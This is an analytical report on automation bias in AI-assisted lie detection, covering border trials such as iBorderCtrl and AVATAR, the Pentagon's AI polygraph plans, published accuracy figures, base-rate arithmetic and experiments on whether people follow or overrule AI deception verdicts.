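# Automation bias in AI-assisted lie detection: why examiners follow verdicts they doubt, and which safeguards have been tested

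## What happens when an AI tells an examiner that someone is lying?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, and to discount information that contradicts it. It matters in lie detection because the person who must act on a computer's assessment of someone's truthfulness usually has impressions and evidence of their own. In this report, an examiner is anyone whose job includes judging whether someone is lying, such as a border officer, a polygraph examiner or an investigator who vets staff for access to secrets.

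An AI lie detector gives the examiner a score, a verdict, or both. The score is a number on a scale, and the verdict is "lie" or "truth", depending on whether the score crosses a threshold. The examiner then decides whether to let the person through, ask more questions, order a search or write an unfavourable report. The border projects described below all left that decision to a human officer, and Pentagon officials say their own plans would do the same.

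### One interview, from webcam to tablet

In 2019 a reporter tried iBorderCtrl, a research project with about €4.5 million of EU funding, before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Travellers logged on to a website from their own computers and uploaded an image of their passport. An animated man in uniform then asked for their surname, citizenship and the purpose of their trip. They answered aloud while the webcam recorded their faces.

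O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, set out how an early version of the detector worked. The software finds the head and eyes in each frame of video and notes their state, for example whether the left eye is closed or half closed. It follows 38 such channels and summarises them over slots of one second. A neural network then turns each slot into a number between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The researchers had trained it on recordings of 32 people who played honest or dishonest travellers, some with a forbidden item in their suitcase. The score for one answer is the plain average of its slots:

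D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the slot scores, and n is the number of slots in which the software found the face and both eyes.

An answer that scores −0.05 or below counts as truthful, and one that scores +0.05 or above counts as deceptive. Answers in between count as "unknown", as do answers with no usable slot. The researchers chose these starting thresholds by experiment and expected to adjust them once the pilot was running.

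An answer with three usable slots that score +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1 averages about +0.07, so the verdict is "deceptive". An examiner who sees only that word cannot tell that the call was close, or that one of the three slots pointed clearly the other way. The "unknown" band covers a twentieth of the scale, and one usable second of video is enough to produce a verdict.

At the border, the traveller showed a QR code. The guard scanned it with a handheld tablet, took fingerprints and compared the image of the traveller's face from the avatar interview with the passport. The tablet also displayed a score out of 100. If the system classed a traveller as deceptive, the tablet showed "medium risk" or "high risk", depending on how many answers the system had marked as false.

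The reporter had answered every question honestly, but the system marked four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman who looked at the result said the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw the result only after filing a request under European privacy law.

This interview ended with a wrong verdict that had no visible effect. The article gives no reason why the police did not act. They may have believed her, or they may have regarded the interview as an experiment that did not count. An observer cannot tell which, and this is a recurring difficulty in studying how people use these systems.

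Other systems follow the same steps with different data. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. EyeDetect, a commercial product, uses infrared cameras to measure pupils and eye movements while a person answers questions on a screen, then produces a "credibility score". VeriPol searches written robbery reports for patterns that might indicate a false report. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* describes it as a Spanish police tool.

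Systems also differ in how they display their results. The AVATAR kiosk, a US project, showed officers a colour for each answer rather than one verdict on the whole person. In its first trial at the US border, it analysed only the voice and compared each answer with the applicant's own baseline, so that someone who was nervous throughout would not stand out. Green meant a normal reading, orange meant that one vocal measure was abnormal, and red meant that more than one was.

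### Which of these systems are in use

Polygraph tests are in use. The AI interviewers at borders were trials, and the Pentagon's AI-scored polygraph is still research.

The University of Arizona developed AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time) with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. In autumn 2010, its developers tested a prototype kiosk on EU border guards in Warsaw. Half of the guards packed mock bombs into suitcases and tried to get past the kiosk. According to Security Today (2011), it caught all of the mock bombers but also produced some false positives.

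Two trials followed in Nogales, Arizona, in December 2011 and January 2012 and then in August 2012, with real applicants to SENTRI, a programme that lets pre-approved travellers cross the US–Mexico border faster. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues report 258 interviews in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*. The kiosk flagged about two thirds of answers green in the first trial and 61% in the second, and 3% to 4% red. Its output did not affect decisions on the applications, and the trials did not test whether the flags were right.

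The observers noted that some officers did not know the kiosk came with a tablet application, and that others did not consistently look at it. The officers had no formal training, and one thought "voice quality" measured how well the microphone had picked up the answer. The observers also noted that officers who had learned to watch for behavioural cues might ignore an analysis of the voice. In one interview the system marked 16 of 21 answers as suspicious, and the officer had to tap each flagged answer separately. These are anecdotes from a trial in which the flags had no consequences, but they mostly show officers neglecting the system, with little sign of deference to it.

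AVATAR was then field-tested with Frontex, the EU's border agency, at Bucharest airport from 9 to 13 December 2013, as announced in the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013). By January 2017, Canada's border agency was also helping to test it, according to Norman's *Lie detector technology tested by customs in Canada* (2017).

The iBorderCtrl pilots ran in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, covers work up to 31 August 2019. It describes a risk tool that combined the results of the various checks and sorted travellers by risk, "thus supporting the decision-making of the border guard". The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes iBorderCtrl as a completed research project, with deception detection as one of several components. Both iBorderCtrl and AVATAR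 have since quietly faded away, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026), a Hungarian report drawing on MIT Technology Review.

US agencies still used the polygraph in security vetting in January 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026). Qubit relays a New York Times report from September 2026 that the Pentagon had tested about fifty Joint Staff officers after a leak to the press. Usually, the instrument records the body's reactions and a human examiner interprets them. Computer scoring is not new to the profession; an issue of its journal, *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2020), lists an article on it. It is harder to establish how often examiners consult a computed score in real cases.

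The Pentagon's proposed Polygraph Next programme would replace some of the attached sensors with contactless ones and add machine-learning algorithms to help score the test. Digital Trends reports that the Pentagon requested $6.42 million for fiscal 2027 and about $30.3 million through 2031. Congress had not approved the money by 25 September 2026.

It has since become less clear what kind of AI the programme would use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, is in charge of the programme. In its latest statement, reported in Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (5 October 2026), the agency said that its active research does not use generative AI, large language models, or analysis of faces or voices. It did not address the other kinds of models described in its earlier slides, which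 look for "deceptive speech" in language. Budget documents still list AI scoring algorithms and "decision aids".

EyeDetect has come closer to live use in security vetting. The Defense Intelligence Agency had begun operational testing by 2022, with mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. As of 2025, no directive authorised using such scores as evidence in clearance decisions.

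On systems that analyse text, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that computational lie detection has not yet reached real-life settings. This seems slightly too sweeping given VeriPol, though a passing mention in the press does not show that Spanish officers rely on it today.

### Why an examiner might want the help

People are poor at telling lies from truths. *Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment* (Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins, 2009) cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which pooled many earlier experiments. When half of the messages were lies, people were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Professional experience does not significantly improve accuracy, according to the research that Loconte and colleagues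 review. Structured methods of interviewing people or coding what they said can reach about 70%, but they take time and trained staff.

Part of the trouble, according to evidence cited by Jensen and colleagues, is that people rely on behaviours that do not distinguish liars and can follow only a few cues at once. A system that tracks dozens of measurements helps only if those measurements carry information about lying. David Markowitz, a communication researcher whom Military Times interviewed, sees no reliable cues for humans or machines to find.

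People also judge more statements to be true than actually are, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains it with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty because most communication is honest and a small number of prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. It also holds that people become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an inconsistency, a hidden motive or a warning from a third party.

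Believing people by default is sensible in everyday life, because most of what they say is true. It suits an examiner less well, because the examiner's job is to find the rare lie. On Levine's account, an AI verdict of "lie" could work as a third-party warning. Whether that warning is strong enough to overcome the default, and whether working examiners share the default at all, are empirical questions.

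Speed and consistency are more mundane reasons to use AI. An officer in Nogales asked each applicant about 20 standard questions and saw perhaps eight to ten applicants a day. Officers there felt that paperwork interfered with their ability to detect deception. O'Shea and colleagues argue that human observers tire and disagree with one another, and a Pentagon official told reporters that AI allows "standardized, objective data analysis". However, a system can be fast and treat everyone identically but still be wrong about many of them.

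### Hits, false alarms and where to draw the line

Accuracy alone does not show how often someone catches lies or mistakes truths for lies. In a test where half the statements are lies, someone who called every statement true would be 50% correct but would never catch a liar. Researchers therefore report the hit rate, which is the share of lies that a person or system calls lies, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of truths that they call lies. The accusation rate is the share of all statements called lies, rightly or wrongly.

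In the Warsaw test, the kiosk caught every mock bomber, but a kiosk that flagged everyone would also have had a hit rate of 100%. We can't judge how well the Warsaw kiosk did without also knowing how many innocent guards it flagged.

In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, these rates depend on the judge's sensitivity and criterion. Jensen and colleagues apply the theory to lie detection. Each statement arouses some suspicion in the judge, and lies arouse more on average, but some truths arouse more than some lies. Sensitivity is how far apart lies and truths are on this scale of suspicion. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the judge starts saying "lie". Better cues improve sensitivity, but a judge who only moves the criterion will miss fewer lies by wrongly doubting more truths, or the reverse.

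The table shows an invented example with 100 lies and 100 truths. The suspicion scores for lies and truths form two bell curves of equal width, and the average lie scores one standard deviation higher than the average truth. Sensitivity is the same in every row, and only the criterion changes.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accusation rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (at the average score for truths) | 84% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
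| Middle (halfway between the averages) | 69% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| High (half a standard deviation above the average lie) | 31% | 7% | 19% | 62% |

The bottom row shows truth bias. A judge with a high criterion rarely accuses an honest person but misses most liars. A judge in the top row is equally good at telling liars from honest people, but catches most liars and accuses half of the honest people.

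Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to compare sensitivity independently of the criterion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie ranks as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is about 0.76 in all three rows. The last two columns also depend on the base rate, the share of people examined who are lying, which is 50% in the table and probably far lower in a border queue.

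AI-assisted lie detection involves two criteria. The designers set the first when they choose the system's threshold, long before the examiner meets the traveller. The iBorderCtrl researchers, for example, chose ±0.05. The examiner sets the second by deciding how much evidence they need to act on a verdict of "lie" or to set it aside, and they cannot do this sensibly without knowing the first.

### Doubting the machine and signing anyway

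Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. The Hungarian police would have made one if they had searched the reporter because of her score, even though her papers were in order and her story made sense. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An officer might overlook a traveller's contradictory account of where he is staying because every answer on the tablet is green.

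Examiners show automation bias when they give a system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, so identifying the bias requires knowing how reliable the system is. If a system is right 80% of the time and an examiner working alone is right 54% of the time, with nothing else to go on, an examiner who always follows the system will be wrong in one case out of five but will still do much better than by ignoring it. Following a wrong verdict therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. Military Times reports warnings from technologists that automation bias may further erode the reliability of polygraph testing. Testing that prediction requires evidence from people who have seen such verdicts.

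Evidence on this question has to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is how reliable a person believes the system to be, and reliance is how far their decision moves towards its output. An examiner might think that her department's new software is little better than a coin toss. After an hour with an applicant she believes him, but the software's verdict is "lie", and she reports that he was deceptive. She would score low on a questionnaire about trust in the software, even though she followed its verdict.

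The reverse happens as well. An officer in Nogales could have thought highly of the kiosk and never opened the tablet.

Another reason agreement is a poor measure of reliance is that the examiner may have decided that the applicant was lying before she saw the verdict, in which case it didn't change her decision. To measure reliance, a researcher has to know or estimate what she would have decided without the system.

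Examiners can follow the system when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance), and these failures call for opposite remedies. An experiment that counts how often people follow the AI, without separating wrong verdicts from correct ones, cannot distinguish good judgment from either failure. A single episode at a border post cannot do so either. The Hungarian police did nothing about a verdict of deception, and no harm came of it because the reporter was honest. If she had been lying, the same inaction would have meant ignoring a correct warning.

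## How much is the AI's verdict worth?

Published accuracy figures for AI lie detectors range from well below chance to about 95%, and much of that spread comes from which people and statements researchers chose for the test.

### How accurate the detectors are now

The largest body of evidence concerns systems that analyse words. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 models from 25 years of research. On sets with equal numbers of lies and truths, the models averaged 74.4% accuracy, far above unaided judgment and close to the 70% or so that structured hand coding reaches. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70–75% for detecting lies from words. They still regard software as the best option, since it matches hand coding without the labour.

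Newer technology has not raised accuracy much. Language models trained further on labelled lies and truths did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a judgment, did 1.2 points worse. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the latest models.

An examiner should probably expect accuracy below 74%. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and about 42% studied fake reviews. In the most heavily reused dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a model can score well by telling the two groups of writers apart. Predicted accuracy was 80.5% for online experiments but 62% for offline ones, which are closer to an interview at a border. The offline estimate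 is very uncertain (45% to 76%).

General-purpose chatbots do worse when researchers simply ask them who is lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged recordings of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, and there it tended to believe the speakers. When it judged interrogations about cheating, it called more than three quarters of the interviewees liars.

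*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the university's own account of the studies, reports that in one of them the model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. It therefore accused about 80% of the honest people. With equal numbers of liars and honest people, its overall accuracy would be 53%, barely better than chance. A model that accuses most people makes more mistakes when more of them are honest. In another setting, with a realistic base rate of lying, accuracy fell to 15.9%, while human judges are right more than 70% of the time there.

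Gemini-1.5-flash was a small model from 2024. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four newer language models expert guidance and tested them on 700 statements. The guidance came from seven theories of deception, including Levine's own truth-default theory. Every prompt described a theory's core principles. In half of the runs, the software also searched that theory's main publications and gave the model the six most relevant passages. The passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without.

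The choice of theory changed how suspicious the models were. They judged 88% of statements true with truth-default theory and 32% with an approach that looks for checkable details, but accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. In signal detection terms, the theories greatly changed the models' criterion for judging a statement true but barely changed their sensitivity, or ability to tell true statements from false ones. Two of the four models, gpt-4o and llama3, date from 2024, and the newer claude-sonnet-4-6 was the most accurate, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

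Systems that analyse video have a similar record. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report a competition in which 18 teams trained detectors on courtroom, laboratory and game-show recordings, and the organisers tested the detectors on other data. The winning system was right 71% of the time. The second- and third-placed systems were right about 57% of the time, but their F1 scores were only 8 and 11 out of 100. F1 combines the share of lies caught with the share of accusations that are right, so these two systems probably labelled almost every recording truthful.

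The most impressive recent accuracy figure, 94.9%, comes from a different kind of test. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, had 20 people steal exam questions from a lecturer's office and 19 others wait without learning anything about the theft. Everyone then looked at sets of four pictures, and one picture in each set showed a detail of the crime, such as the thief's cap. A classifier using eye movements and pupil size identified 18 of the 20 thieves and cleared all 19 innocent people. A polygraph examiner's scoring was right for 30 of the 34 people with usable recordings.

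This method detects recognition of a secret detail, so the examiner must already know something that only a guilty person would recognise. Routine questions about the purpose of a trip don't involve such a detail. The sample is also small. A system that wrongly flags 15% of innocent people would still clear 19 out of 19 about one time in 20. Two other classifiers that the researchers trained on the same eye data reached only 64% and 74%.

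### Why accuracy falls in a new setting

A classifier learns whatever differences separate the lies from the truths in its training data. Some of these may come from lying, but others come from the topic, the writers or the way the researchers collected the statements, and those disappear when examiners use the classifier on different people.

*Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (Miller, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from an exercise in which soldiers defused simulated bombs in teams of five, each with two secret saboteurs. The researchers included staff of the agency in charge of Polygraph Next. After the exercise, a computer-generated interviewer asked everyone eight open questions, and the saboteurs had to lie when necessary to protect their cover.

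The 76 soldiers' interviews were too few to train on, so the researchers had an AI tool invent 1,000 more, half truthful and half deceptive. The best classifier trained on these was right about 93% of the invented interviews it had not seen. On the real interviews, the best system was FranklinAsk, a commercial language model that drew on summaries of nine research papers. It was right 48.7% of the time, while calling every soldier honest would have been right 61% of the time. The reported rates imply that FranklinAsk caught 21 of the 30 saboteurs and wrongly flagged 30 of the 46 honest soldiers.

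The classifiers seem to have learned how a language model writes when asked to sound deceptive, which would explain the gap in accuracy between the invented and real interviews. In the researchers' language analysis, 25 features of grammar and word choice differed reliably between liars and truth-tellers in the invented interviews, but none did in the real ones after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 76 soldiers, the true accuracy on the real interviews could be ten points higher or lower than measured, but that would not close a gap of more than 40 points.

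This can happen even when the training data are not artificial. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for statements that they either believed or did not believe. An argument could therefore be factually correct and still be a lie. Models that did well on an established collection of deceptive opinions performed near chance on these arguments. The words and phrases that predicted lying also varied between datasets. Arguing for something you don't believe is an unusual sort of lie, and a traveller who invents a hotel booking may leave more signs of lying. Still, the study shows that a model can score well on one kind of lie and poorly on another.

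A classifier can be less accurate on a new population even when the topic stays the same. Velutharambath and colleagues review research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. People who answer in a second language also tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts, which resemble lies even when they are true. If a classifier trained on native speakers were used at a border, where many people answer in a second language, most of its false alarms could involve those people.

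The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy drops by up to 4.7 points on average when researchers test a model on a different dataset. Researchers had tested only 24% of models this way. The average may understate the loss on a new kind of lie, because a different dataset may contain much the same kind of statement. In some studies that moved a model from one kind of lie to another, such as from false opinions to false intentions, accuracy fell to chance. An examiner who knows only a system's published accuracy cannot tell which of these cases applies to the person in front of her.

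### One machine, two base rates

A verdict can lose most of its value even if the classifier works as well as it did in testing. The classifier that von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* is a useful example because they published both its hit rate and its errors on truthful statements. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend, and offered a £2 bonus for a false statement that another participant believed. After quality checks, 1,536 statements remained. The researchers trained the language model BERT on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every statement had been used for testing.

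The classifier caught 80.78% of the lies and cleared 52.94% of the truths. Its false alarm rate was therefore 47.06%, and its accuracy on this balanced set was 66.86%.

Suppose it judges 1,000 statements, of which 500 are lies:

- Lies flagged: 500 × 0.8078 ≈ 404
- Truths flagged: 500 × 0.4706 ≈ 235
- Share of "lie" verdicts that are right: 404 / (404 + 235) ≈ 63%

Suppose the classifier judges 1,000 travellers, 10 of whom are lying. This 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share of liars in a border queue. The example also assumes that a classifier trained on weekend plans would keep its hit rate and false alarm rate at a border, though it would probably do worse.

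- Liars flagged: 10 × 0.8078 ≈ 8
- Honest travellers flagged: 990 × 0.4706 ≈ 466
- Share of "lie" verdicts that are right: 8 / (8 + 466) ≈ 1.7%

The general formula is:

share of accusations that are right = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

In the formula, h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate. The table gives the result for three base rates.

| Liars among 1,000 people | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | "Lie" verdicts that are right |
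|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 404 | 235 | 63% |
| 100 | 81 | 424 | 16% |
| 10 | 8 | 466 | 1.7% |

In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, participants who judged the statements without help were right 46.47% of the time, which is not statistically different from guessing. They knew that half of the statements were lies. They would have done better by following the classifier every time, but participants who saw its verdicts often didn't follow them. At the border, following every verdict would mean accusing 466 honest people to catch eight liars.

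Even a more accurate system can make mostly false accusations when few people lie. At a base rate of 1%, a system with the same hit rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its accusations to be right. The results from the eye-tracking classifier's 19 innocent participants cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, it would flag about 150 of the 990 honest travellers.

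The weekend-plans classifier would still provide some information at the border. About two of the 526 travellers it cleared would be lying (0.4%), compared with 1.7% of those it flagged. That difference might be enough to decide who gets one more routine question, but it falls far short of justifying an unfavourable report.

### When a verdict should change the examiner's mind

The same arithmetic gives a benchmark for how much reliance a verdict warrants. It is easiest to see with odds, the chance that the person is lying divided by the chance that they are not. A "lie" verdict multiplies the examiner's earlier odds by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate:

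odds after a "lie" verdict = odds before × (h / f)

For this classifier, h / f is 0.8078 / 0.4706, or about 1.7. Suppose an examiner has spent an hour with an applicant and puts the chance that he is lying at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A "lie" verdict raises the odds to 1.7 to 4, or a 30% chance. She should be somewhat less sure of him and perhaps ask more questions, but she should still think he is probably honest. If she reports him as deceptive because of the verdict, she has given it too much weight, even if he later turns out to have lied.

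After a "lie" verdict from this classifier, the examiner should think the person is probably lying only if she already put the chance above about 37%. For a "truth" verdict, the multiplier is the share of lies missed divided by the share of truths cleared, 0.1922 / 0.5294, or about 0.36. She should still think the person is probably lying after that verdict if her initial estimate was above about 73%. If her estimate was between 37% and 73%, her conclusion should match the verdict.

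A participant in a balanced experiment who cannot tell lies from truths starts at 50%, inside that band, and should follow the machine. An examiner at a border where 1% of travellers lie starts far below the band, so her doubt about a "lie" verdict is justified when she has no particular evidence against the traveller. People who ignore a detector in an experiment where half of the statements are lies are therefore under-relying on it, but the same behaviour could be sensible at a border.

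The benchmark is only as accurate as the estimate the examiner starts with. Unaided judgment is barely better than guessing, so an impression from someone's manner should hardly move that estimate from the base rate, while a forged document or a hotel with no record of the booking should move it a lot. The calculation also assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to the evidence she has already considered. If she distrusts an applicant because his answers are short and vague, and the software flagged him for the same reason, the verdict adds less than the formula implies.

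### What the word "lie" leaves out

A verdict shown alone includes none of the numbers in this calculation, so the examiner can't tell from it whether 63% or 1.7% of such verdicts are right.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough. A second classifier with the two success rates swapped would catch 52.94% of lies and clear 80.78% of truths. Its accuracy on a balanced test would also be 66.86%. But among the 1,000 travellers, it would flag about 190 honest people instead of 466 and catch five liars instead of eight. An examiner therefore needs the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, measured on people and questions like those she deals with.

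She also needs a reasonable estimate of the base rate, which is hard to get. Border agencies can count only the lies they discover.

The score would also help if someone had measured how often people with that score are lying, but for many scores nobody has. Miller and colleagues had FranklinAsk rate each person's likelihood of deception from 1 to 10 and used the invented interviews to choose 4.5 as the best cut-off. With the same cut-off, the system flagged 51 of the 76 real soldiers as deceptive, though only 30 were saboteurs.

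## Do people adopt the verdict or overrule it?

Researchers have run three online experiments on whether lay people follow an AI lie detector when judging written statements. Most participants who were shown a bare verdict without asking for it seem to have kept the view they would have held anyway, usually that the writer was honest. A minority chose to pay to see the verdict, and they nearly always followed it.

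### Free to overrule the machine

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 descriptions of the most important thing people planned to do in the next seven days. Some writers described a real plan, while others were given a stranger's plan and pretended it was their own. The researchers trained a classifier on four fifths of the descriptions, using counts of words in 93 categories, and tested it on the rest. The classifier scored each description from 0 (truthful) to 100 (deceptive).

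Next, 586 participants judged 325 of the test statements by moving a slider on the same scale, and earned 25p for each correct judgment. One group saw only the statements, and their slider started at 50. For the other two groups, the slider started at the machine's score. The second group could move it anywhere, and the third by at most ten points either way. The researchers told both of these groups that the starting point was an AI program's judgment, but not how accurate the program was.

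| Who judged | Correct | Hit rate | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 50% | 24% | 22% | 0.52 |
| Participants free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 24% | 0.49 |
| Participants limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Machine alone | 69% | 76% | 40% | 0.75 |

These figures use the average answer of about three participants per statement. Participants who could overrule the machine did no better than those who had never seen its score. In both groups, final verdicts matched the machine's on 47% of statements. If the participants and the machine had judged independently, each calling lies as often as they did here, they would have agreed on about 46%.

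The participants' failure to use the score was surprisingly complete. The slider started at the machine's number, which might have been expected to pull some answers toward it, and even a partial pull would have raised the participants' AUC above 0.5. The margin of error runs up to 0.55, so the experiment may have missed a small effect.

In the published counts, participants who were free to overrule the machine rejected 114 of its 215 correct verdicts (53%) and 51 of its 95 wrong ones (54%), so they showed no ability to pick out its mistakes.

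Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias, because participants mostly moved the slider towards "truthful" and moved lies almost twice as far in that direction as truths. The difference between lies and truths is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lies started further from "truthful" on average. Anyone who ignored the starting point and gave every statement the same answer would also have moved the lies further. Participants called only about a quarter of the statements lies, which is better evidence of truth bias.

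The ten-point limit kept accuracy close to the machine's, mainly by preventing participants from changing much. They could still reverse the verdicts on the 180 of 325 statements that scored between 40 and 60. They reversed 51, making 28 right answers wrong and 23 wrong answers right. Neither group did better than the machine on these uncertain cases, which one might hope people would settle. The machine was right on 62% of the 180 statements, the limited group on 59% and the group free to overrule on 55%.

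The limited group made far fewer false accusations than the machine (26% against 40%) but missed more lies. Their AUCs were almost the same, so the group was about as good as the machine at telling lies from truths but used a stricter criterion for calling a statement a lie. A designer could get much the same result by raising the machine's threshold, without asking anyone to read the statements.

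### A verdict imposed and a verdict for sale

Participants in that experiment saw a score they had not requested. Von Schenk and colleagues also used their weekend-plans classifier to test what happens when people can choose whether to see a verdict.

Each of their 2,040 participants judged one statement as true or false, knowing that half were lies, and earned 50p for a correct answer. They also knew that the writer could be sure of a bonus only if they did not accuse the writer of lying, so an accusation could cost a stranger money. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 510:

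- The first group had no AI.
- The second group always saw the classifier's verdict.
- The third group could buy the verdict for 5p.
- The fourth group received the same offer, but anyone who tried to buy learned that the verdict was unavailable and got the 5p back.

According to the supplement by von Schenk and colleagues, the instructions for the last three groups described the classifier as "state-of-the-art". *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on disclosing accuracy figures, notes that the instructions omitted the classifier's accuracy of 67%.

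| Group | Accusation rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| Verdict offered but withheld | 23% | 22% | 25% | 48% |
| Classifier alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

The false alarm rates can be calculated from the other published figures. Always showing the verdict raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and almost all of the extra accusations were correct. Chance probably made the benefit look a little larger than it was, because the group without AI happened to accuse honest writers more often than liars. Participants who always saw the verdict still did worse than the classifier alone.

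When the verdict was always displayed, 40% of those who saw "lie" called the statement a lie, and 87% of those who saw "truth" called it true. In the group that could buy the verdict, 31% did. Of these buyers, 85% followed a "lie" verdict and 94% followed a "truth" verdict. Results were similar in an earlier version of the experiment, summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which 33% chose to use the algorithm and 86% of them accused the writer when it flagged a lie.

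Declining to buy the verdict cost participants very little. Someone who follows this classifier is right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. With 50p at stake, the verdict was worth about 8p on average, or 3p after paying for it. Participants could not calculate this because they did not know the classifier's accuracy.

### Are people more resistant to a "lie" verdict?

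Participants agreed with the classifier 87% of the time when its verdict was "truth" and 40% when it was "lie", but many would have agreed without seeing the verdict. In the group without AI, 81% called the statement true. If people would have judged the flagged and cleared statements alike, then showing "truth" raised agreement with that verdict only from 81% to 87%, while showing "lie" raised accusations from 19% to 40%. On that assumption, the "lie" verdict changed more decisions, so the gap in agreement doesn't show that people resist accusations and welcome reassurance.

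A fairer comparison is the share of people who switched among those who would have disagreed with the verdict. About 81 in every 100 people would have called the statement true, and about 21 of those 81 (26%) switched when the verdict was "lie". About 19 in every 100 would have called it a lie, and about 6 of those 19 (32%) switched when the verdict was "truth".

The same calculation works for the buyers. Among people who tried to buy a verdict and could not get one, 28% made an accusation. This is the best guide to how often the buyers would have made an accusation without a verdict.

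| | Accused with no verdict | Accused after "lie" | Accused after "truth" | Switched to "lie" | Switched to "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict always shown | 19% | 40% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| Verdict bought | 28% | 85% | 6% | 79% | 80% |

In both rows, among people who would otherwise have disagreed with the verdict, roughly the same share adopted it whether it was "lie" or "truth". The "truth" figures are imprecise because only 184 people in the first row and 54 in the second saw that verdict. The calculation also assumes that no verdict pushed anyone in the opposite direction. Even so, most of the gap between 40% and 87% could arise because people start out believing the writer. A "truth" verdict therefore mostly matches what they already think, whereas following a "lie" verdict usually means changing their minds. The calculation doesn't show why they start out believing the writer,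 or whether they also fear making an accusation.

The difference still matters in practice because, if examiners behaved like the participants who always saw the verdict, they would not follow most "lie" verdicts, including the correct ones.

### Did the people who would not have asked ignore the verdict?

Von Schenk and colleagues go further and infer that, in the group that always saw the verdict, the people who would not have chosen to see it disregarded it completely.

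The arithmetic fits. In the group that could buy the verdict, 31% bought it, and 85% of the buyers followed a "lie". The other 69% accused about 20% of the time without seeing anything. If the group that always saw the verdict contained the same mixture of people, and the second kind ignored it, the share who accused after a "lie" verdict should be:

0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% ≈ 40%

The observed figure was 40%. A similar calculation for "truth" verdicts predicts that about 15% would still accuse, and 13% did.

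The fit doesn't prove the claim, because the calculation assumes that would-be buyers follow a free verdict as faithfully as one they have bought. Suppose that only 60% of them follow "lie" when it simply appears on the screen. The remaining participants must then have accused 31% of the time to produce the same total:

0.31 × 60% + 0.69 × 31% ≈ 40%

On those numbers, the verdict did influence people who would never have asked for it, since their accusation rate rose from 20% to 31%. The experiment does not show which of these two possibilities is correct.

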